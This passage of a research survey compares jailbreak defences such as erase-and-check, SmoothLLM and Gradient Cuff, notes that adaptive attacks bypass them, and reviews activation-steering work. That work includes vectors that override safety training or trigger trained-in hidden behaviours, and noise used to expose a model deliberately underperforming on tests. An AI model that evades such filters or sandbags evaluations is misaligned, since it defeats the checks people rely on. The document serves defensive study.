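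GreedyEC is a directed search that tries deleting each token in turn, keeps the deletion that most raises the filter's "harmful" score, and repeats. With nine deletions, the filter caught more than 94 per cent of attacks with up to 20 added tokens, so it usually detected even the longest attacks with fewer than half of their added tokens removed. For a 100-token prompt, nine rounds take 864 filter checks, regardless of where the added tokens are.

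GradEC gives every token a weight between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and uses the filter's gradients to adjust all the weights at once. At each step it rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and checks the resulting text. It caught only 76 per cent of attacks after 100 steps, probably because the gradients are computed for partly deleted tokens, which don't exist in real text, so an improvement can disappear when the weights are rounded.

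| Method | Altered prompts detected | False alarms | Time per prompt | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, blocks of up to 20 tokens | 100% of the test set | 1.7% | 0.30 s | yes |
| RandEC, 30% of suffix deletions | over 90% | at most 2% | under 0.03 s | no |
| GreedyEC, 9 deletions | over 94% | under 4% | under 0.06 s | no |
| GradEC, 100 steps | 76% | not reported | under 0.4 s | no |

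All three faster versions lose the guarantee because they can skip the one deletion that restores the original request. RandEC keeps a weaker guarantee because it checks that deletion 30 per cent of the time, whatever the suffix. The attacks in these tests targeted only the filter, so the detection rates for the three faster versions could be lower against an attacker who also accounts for the deletions.

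### Voting over random character changes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the chatbot on every copy. If more than half of the answers comply with a harmful request, it returns one of those answers. Otherwise, it returns one that does not comply.

The method relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10 per cent of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If an attack fails once any eight characters in the suffix have changed, it fails on a single random copy nearly four times in five, and against a vote over ten copies about 99 per cent of the time.

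GCG succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 51 per cent of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1 per cent when it randomly replaced characters in more than six copies of each prompt. Producing one GCG suffix takes about 256,000 queries, so a few random queries undid a long directed search. SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, which disguises a request in ordinary language and has no fragile suffix. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

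Robey and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed success rate for the defence, but it assumes that an attack always fails once k characters of its suffix have changed, and never before. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this and found no such threshold. For GCG on Llama 2, the success rate after k random replacements followed the curve

0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

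After six changes, about 4 per cent of attacks still worked, and the fitted curve never falls below 1.3 per cent. The revised certificate instead assumes that at most a fraction ε of attacks survive k or more changes. A single copy then defeats the attack with probability at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more changes land in the suffix. This assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from attacks the tester has already measured. A new attack could have a higher ε, whereas the guarantee of erase-and-check holds for every suffix up to the length limit.

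Random changes also make models worse at answering ordinary questions. When 5 per cent of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies of a question, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. Robey and colleagues avoided such a loss on a test of instruction-following by using a variant that can answer the original prompt after the vote.

### Measuring how sharply refusal changes

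Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, avoid the problem of discrete text by perturbing embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens. Their detector needs access to the inside of the model, so only its developer or someone with a copy can run it. It has two stages:

1. Sample ten answers to the prompt, and reject it if more than half are refusals.
2. Add a random vector to the embeddings of all the tokens, sample ten more answers, and record how much the refusal rate changes. Repeat for ten random vectors, combine the results into an estimate of the slope, and reject the prompt if the slope is too steep.

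The two stages take up to 110 queries. The method uses harmless prompts to set the slope threshold for a target false-alarm rate, normally 5 per cent.

The second stage resembles how label-only attacks estimate a direction from random queries, but ten vectors are enough because the detector needs only the length of the slope. The reported lengths suggest that this stage measures something quite close to SmoothLLM's vote. Llama 2 represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so if the model always answers the original prompt and always refuses the noisy versions, averaging the ten estimates gives a length of about 1,012. (The published formula adds the estimates, but the reported lengths fit an average.) The median for GCG prompts on Llama 2 was 1,013, so random noise apparently turned consistent compliance into consistent refusal for at least half of these prompts.

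Adding the second stage raised the share of jailbreaks the detector refused from 70 to 88 per cent on Llama 2 and from 30 to 74 per cent on Vicuna.

### Comparing the defences

Hu and colleagues compared the defences on six kinds of jailbreak and 100 harmless prompts, allowing about 110 queries for each perturbation method. They included a perplexity filter, which leaves the prompt unchanged and rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

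| Defence | Llama 2: jailbreaks refused | Llama 2: harmless prompts refused | Vicuna: jailbreaks refused | Vicuna: harmless prompts refused | Vicuna: time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 73.2% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 5.8% | 0.44 s |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0% | 4.24 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% | 4.59 s |
| Erase-and-check | 86.5% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 86.2% | not reported |

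Erase-and-check refused nearly all harmless prompts in Hu and colleagues' tests but only 2 or 3 per cent in Kumar and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Hu and colleagues used the chatbot itself as the filter, without special training, and took their harmless prompts from real users. If each of 110 checks has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, 99 per cent of harmless prompts will set off at least one. Erase-and-check is therefore practical only if the filter almost never flags a fragment of a harmless prompt.

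SmoothLLM's figures depend on what counts as a success. The table counts refusals, but random changes can garble a request so badly that the chatbot gives a harmless answer without refusing. When GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, 1.9 per cent of attacks on Llama 2 succeeded against SmoothLLM and 2.8 per cent against Gradient Cuff. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff still did better, with 13 per cent of attacks succeeding, compared with 24 per cent against SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM also garbles harmless questions. With 20 per cent of characters changed, Vicuna scored 30 per cent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under Gradient Cuff.

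*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, recommends measuring delay and false alarms as well as detection. It expects methods that need several complete answers to be slow, as SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff were in this test. It also describes later methods that paraphrase or translate each copy of the prompt instead of changing its characters.

### Informed attackers and newer models

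Robey and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about SmoothLLM did no better against it than an ordinary one. However, the attacker had to develop the attack on a substitute for SmoothLLM, because random character changes provide no gradient. Hu and colleagues tested three attacks adapted to Gradient Cuff. Most of the adaptations made little difference, but the adapted version of PAIR reduced the refusal rate on Vicuna from 69 to 36 per cent. The adapted version of GCG lowered the median slope on Vicuna from 876 to 636, still well above the detection threshold of 131.

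These failed attacks are weak evidence of security. Tramèr and colleagues broke image detectors whose designers had reported similar tests, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defences against jailbreaks. Erase-and-check's guarantee holds even against stronger attacks, but it doesn't cover rewording the request or adding more than d tokens.

Nearly all the measurements come from models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Even Kumarappan and Mehrotra's 2025 tests used Llama 2 and Vicuna, and they assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. How often random changes would expose a jailbreak of a current model depends on how fragile current jailbreaks are, and we can't infer that from the 2023 suffixes.

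## Perturbing the internal activations of language models

A tester can change a prompt only by whole tokens. With white-box access, the tester can also change the activations that a language model computes from the prompt, in any direction and by any amount, and see whether the output changes.

A language model passes each token's embedding vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token is an activation. GPT-2 small, an early model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, while Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. Most layers contain an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately.

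A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, is to collect pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as refusing or complying, and subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. The direction therefore comes from labelled examples instead of gradients. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that steering helps on average for many behaviours but has no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs, and that strong steering can degrade the text.

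### How far a random turn gets

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested random directions on GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the last token's activation in ten-token web texts, just before the second layer, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by 68 per cent of its length.

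The flat stretch, which Heimersheim and Mendel call an activation plateau, is a property of real activations. When they applied the same perturbations to artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as real ones, the output began to change at once. Geometry alone could produce a flat stretch, since in 768 dimensions a random turn of 40 degrees typically moves the activation by only about 2 per cent of its length along any one fixed direction, but it would do so from the artificial starting points too.

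Random directions drawn uniformly also had much less effect than directions drawn to match how real activations vary. This is probably because real activations vary mostly within a small subspace, and a uniformly random direction lies mostly outside it. Plain Gaussian noise may therefore make a language model look more stable than noise that resembles real activations would.

### Flat stretches between two prompts

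A random step may miss a boundary, but a path from one prompt's activation to another's must cross one if the two prompts lead to different outputs. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed such paths in five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two prompts' activations, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved.

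Janiak and colleagues moved a model's activation from that of one prompt toward that of another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. Between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate. They infer that the space contains stable regions separated by narrow boundaries, and that prompts with similar meanings share a region. Random steps that miss the boundary cannot explain the flat stretches, because every path was aimed at another prompt's activation.

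Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random parameters gave nearly straight lines. There is less evidence that regions correspond to meaning. It comes from three similar and three dissimilar pairs in the smallest Qwen2 model, and the contrast between the two kinds was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. They also mention seeing similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

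*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The experiments used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, moved the activation from one prompt's to the other's, and recorded the result after every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus slightly flatter and the boundary sharper, and the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered most.

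A small effect in each layer can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose an activation starts 40 per cent of the way from A to B, so its distances from A and B are in the ratio 2:3. If each of 35 layers raised that ratio to the power 1.05, the activation would finish about 10 per cent of the way from A to B. An activation that started at 60 per cent would finish at about 90 per cent.

To find out which part of each layer caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced one part's outputs with their average over the path. Averaging the attention outputs made little difference, but averaging the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive to small changes at the boundaries. Some prompt pairs in the same model produced no plateau, and although the experiments explain the plateaus that did appear, they don't predict which pairs will produce one.

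### Which directions leave the plateau first

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that steps towards another real activation changed the output sooner than random steps did. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that the random directions used for comparison had the original activation subtracted from them, so they were not a clean baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, they used a baseline without this fault to test directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These directions had more or less effect than the baseline depending on how the autoencoder was built.

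A direction can also have a large effect only because the model is sensitive to a broad set of directions around it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. They rotated activations of Gemma-2-9B after an early layer and measured the median change near the end of the model over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change passes a threshold, set separately for each pair.

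Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions, α the angle for a mixture, and φ an angle that sets the proportions of the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted an exponent β to the relation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^β + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^β = 1.

If β is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either pure direction, after allowing for any difference in their sensitivity. If β is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push. For two equally sensitive directions mixed in equal parts, the required sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/β) times as large as for either direction alone. The last column below gives this ratio for the average exponents.

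| Directions | Average β | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (languages, gender, wealth and others) | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| Found by unsupervised search | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
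| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive directions stood out from the controls in all six models, which included Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but the difference amounts to a push only about 6 per cent larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the model's true directions to have higher exponents, because any error in estimating a direction brings β closer to 2. When they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, β fell from about 2.4 to 2.

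They also built a small artificial network whose true directions they knew. With 8,192 input dimensions, steps along two of these directions passed the threshold at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, and random steps passed it at 5.9. The random steps were only about 1.4 times as long, whereas for a single flat boundary they would be about 90 times as long (the square root of 8,192). The ratio is small because the threshold responds to any large enough change, so the boundary surrounds the starting point and every long enough step crosses it. Random noise in activations is therefore much more likely to cause some change than to cause a specific one.

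Rotating activations towards a chosen direction can change a model's output in a specific way. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated Gemma's activations 30 degrees towards the poor end of a "wealth" direction, a story about someone interested in moving to Texas became one about someone who could not afford food.

### Regions that pull activations in

If later layers shrink small perturbations, they may also return perturbed activations to the places where natural ones lie. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, investigated this in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their probe follows a circle around the origin, starting at an activation x and setting off in a chosen perpendicular direction u. At angle θ, the point on the circle is

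γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x/‖x‖ · cos θ + u sin θ),

where u has length 1. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, so the probe changes only the activation's direction.

They passed the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ increased. The output moves slowly where the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together and quickly where they push them apart. Finlayson and colleagues call a region of slow movement between faster ones a basin. With random directions, natural activations lay in basins, and the speed peaked at about 90 degrees on either side.

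A circle through two natural activations usually showed two basins with a barrier of high speed between them, at least when the probe passed through several layers. A circle through two artificial activations with the same averages and correlations usually showed one shared basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.984, depending on the model. This agrees with earlier work. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built from sparse-autoencoder directions.

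The evidence that the model pulls artificial activations towards natural regions comes from how their lengths change in later layers. Natural activations usually grow from layer to layer, but layers often shortened the artificial ones at first. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had moved them into more natural regions. This evidence is indirect, because an activation could grow at a normal rate without carrying sensible content.

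### Steering into another region

Finlayson and colleagues mapped the space around each token of an answer in Llama 3 8B Instruct, along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. Many maps showed two basins. Activations from the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one, and those from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in the other. When the researchers pushed only the first token of the harmless answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens tended to lie there without further steering. This intervention is a single illustration, with no success rate.

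They found similar regions for English, Chinese and Greek in Llama 3.1 8B. English had the largest region, probably because most of the training text was English. To steer from English to Chinese, they subtracted the average English activation at layer 16 from the average Chinese one and added the difference to activations from English text.

Any fixed strength will fall short of the Chinese region for some tokens and overshoot it for others. Finlayson and colleagues' adaptive method traces the speed along the circle for each token and uses the strength that reaches the deepest point of a neighbouring basin. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the method treats the output as already Chinese and adds nothing. The table shows the most likely next token for 10,000 positions in Wikipedia articles, which were used to tune the fixed strength, and 10,000 in other web text, which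 was not. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: another language | Web text: Chinese | Web text: another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

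On unfamiliar text, the adaptive method raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent, closing about two-fifths of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one. On Wikipedia, it closed only about a tenth of the gap. Unlike a fixed strength, it also requires running part of the model repeatedly for every token.

Finlayson and colleagues describe their experiments before the language experiment as largely observational. The maps show where activations lie and how layers stretch the space around them, but a region could correlate with a behaviour without causing it. The language experiment is stronger evidence of causation because it used the map to choose an intervention, which then worked better. However, part of the gain may come from varying the strength between tokens, or from leaving tokens alone when the output is already Chinese. Testing an adaptive method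 that targeted a different point, such as the barrier between two basins, would show how much of the gain depends on the basin itself.

### Searching without a behaviour in mind

Contrastive steering needs examples of the behaviour, so it cannot find one that nobody has thought of. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for directions without such examples. Their method works as follows:

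1. Choose one prompt, an early layer, a later layer and a length R for the steering vector.
2. Start with a vector of length R, add it at the early layer and measure how far the activations at the later layer move.
3. Use gradients to change the vector's direction so that they move as far as possible.
4. Generate text with the finished vector and read it to find out what behaviour has changed.

DeepFool and similar attacks also follow gradients, but they require the user to specify which answer should change. Mack and Turner search only for a large effect, which a person interprets afterwards. From a single prompt, they found vectors that overrode a model's safety training, triggered hidden behaviours trained into a model, and brought out abilities that a model did not normally show.

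Mack and Turner found that, at lengths where their learned vectors produced interesting behaviour, random vectors typically only reworded the model's ordinary answer, if they changed it at all. They infer that the learned vectors point along directions that matter to the model's computation. They compared the two largely by reading the outputs, so the comparison doesn't give a success rate for either kind of vector.

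Other vectors may produce the same behaviour as the one a search finds. A later forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from a vector found by Mack and Turner's method and generated hundreds more, all perpendicular, with much the same effect. This resembles the 50 perpendicular directions that Paiton and colleagues found for images, but it is weaker evidence of a curved boundary. Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation each time, whereas steering vectors can be much longer than necessary. Even a single flat boundary can be crossed by 800 perpendicular steps if each is at least √800 (about 28) times the boundary distance r.

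### When the most sensitive directions mislead

Mack and Turner's results suggest looking for wanted behaviours where the model is most sensitive, but Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They chose a token that signals each wanted behaviour, such as "I" at the start of "I can't help with that", and defined a loss that falls as the model gives that token a higher probability. They then calculated the loss's curvature, or how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector moves in each direction. The 15 directions with the largest curvature are the "sharp" ones.

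Curvature is the same for a direction and its opposite, so it doesn't determine which way to push. Azizi and colleagues therefore projected an ordinary contrastive steering vector onto the sharp directions and rescaled the result to the vector's original length. They tested this method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four behaviours and three layers per model, using 100 prompts and ten strengths. Across the 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the first token favoured the unwanted behaviour in 53 to 100 per cent of cases.

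Random vectors also gave reversal rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most combinations, so the figures do not show that sharp directions are uniquely harmful. A small random step should raise the wanted token's probability about as often as it lowers it. One possible explanation for the high rates is that Azizi and colleagues count a case as reversed if the unwanted token ends up more probable than the wanted one, which may already have been true without steering. Strong random steps may also simply disrupt the model.

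The flattest directions did better than random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and behaviour, but they weren't reliable either. At the best layer for each combination, their reversal rate ranged from 0 per cent for positive sentiment in Qwen to 71 per cent for refusal in the same model.

Removing the sharp part, which made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the steering vector's squared length, gave clearer results. Without steering, Qwen refused 78 per cent of harmful requests. A contrastive vector meant to increase refusals lowered the rate to between 36 and 44 per cent, depending on the layer. With its sharp part removed, the same vector raised the refusal rate above the unsteered level, to between 88 and 98 per cent. The vector without its sharp part did better than the original in all 25 tests on generated text.

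These results are compatible with Mack and Turner's because the two methods measure sensitivity differently. Mack and Turner look for the step of a given length that most changes later activations on one prompt. Azizi and colleagues measure how the probability of one token responds to very small steps, averaged over 12 prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim met a similar problem when they searched for directions with a high exponent β. In preliminary tests, their search returned directions that did not otherwise behave like meaningful features. A large or unusual response can help narrow a search, but showing that a direction crosses the intended boundary requires a separate test of behaviour.

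### Crossing a boundary or damaging the model

A large enough perturbation will change any model's output, because it destroys the information that the later layers need. So if a model stops refusing a request, the perturbation may have moved the activations into a region where the model complies, or it may have left the model unable to produce a coherent refusal.

Tests by Azizi and colleagues suggest that steering along the sharp directions damages the model. At high strength, 70 to 100 per cent of the answers to harmful requests were incoherent. Different measures of the effect also gave conflicting results. With steering at one layer of Qwen, the first token favoured the unwanted behaviour in 99 per cent of cases, which would suggest fewer refusals, but in full answers the model refused nearly all of a set of harmless questions.

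Another check is to reverse the vector. If the original moves a model towards refusal, the reverse should move it towards compliance. The reversed steering vector without its sharp part raised Qwen's rate of full compliance with harmful requests from 2 to 66 per cent. The reversed sharp part alone left that rate at 2 per cent and produced many incoherent partial answers, and it made Llama refuse every time. A vector that causes refusals in both directions is probably disrupting the model rather than controlling it.

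A fuller control would compare each aimed vector with random vectors that disturb the model equally. Vectors of the same length in uniformly random directions usually have less effect, so the tester could lengthen them until they change later activations as much as the aimed vector does. The tester could then measure both the behaviour of interest and an unrelated ability, such as answering factual questions. If only the aimed vector changes the behaviour and factual accuracy stays about the same, that vector has probably pushed the activations across a decision boundary. If the random vectors change the behaviour just as much and accuracy collapses in both cases, damage to the model is the better explanation.

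Random noise in activations or weights sometimes changes a model's behaviour in informative ways, and researchers have used it to look for abilities that a model withholds in tests. Damaging a model usually lowers its score, so a higher score after adding noise would be a sign of a hidden ability.

Suppose a model deliberately answers wrongly and scores 5 per cent on a test with four options per question. Noise that destroyed its knowledge would make it guess, which would raise its score to about 25 per cent by chance. Only a score clearly above 25 per cent would show that the noise had uncovered an ability.
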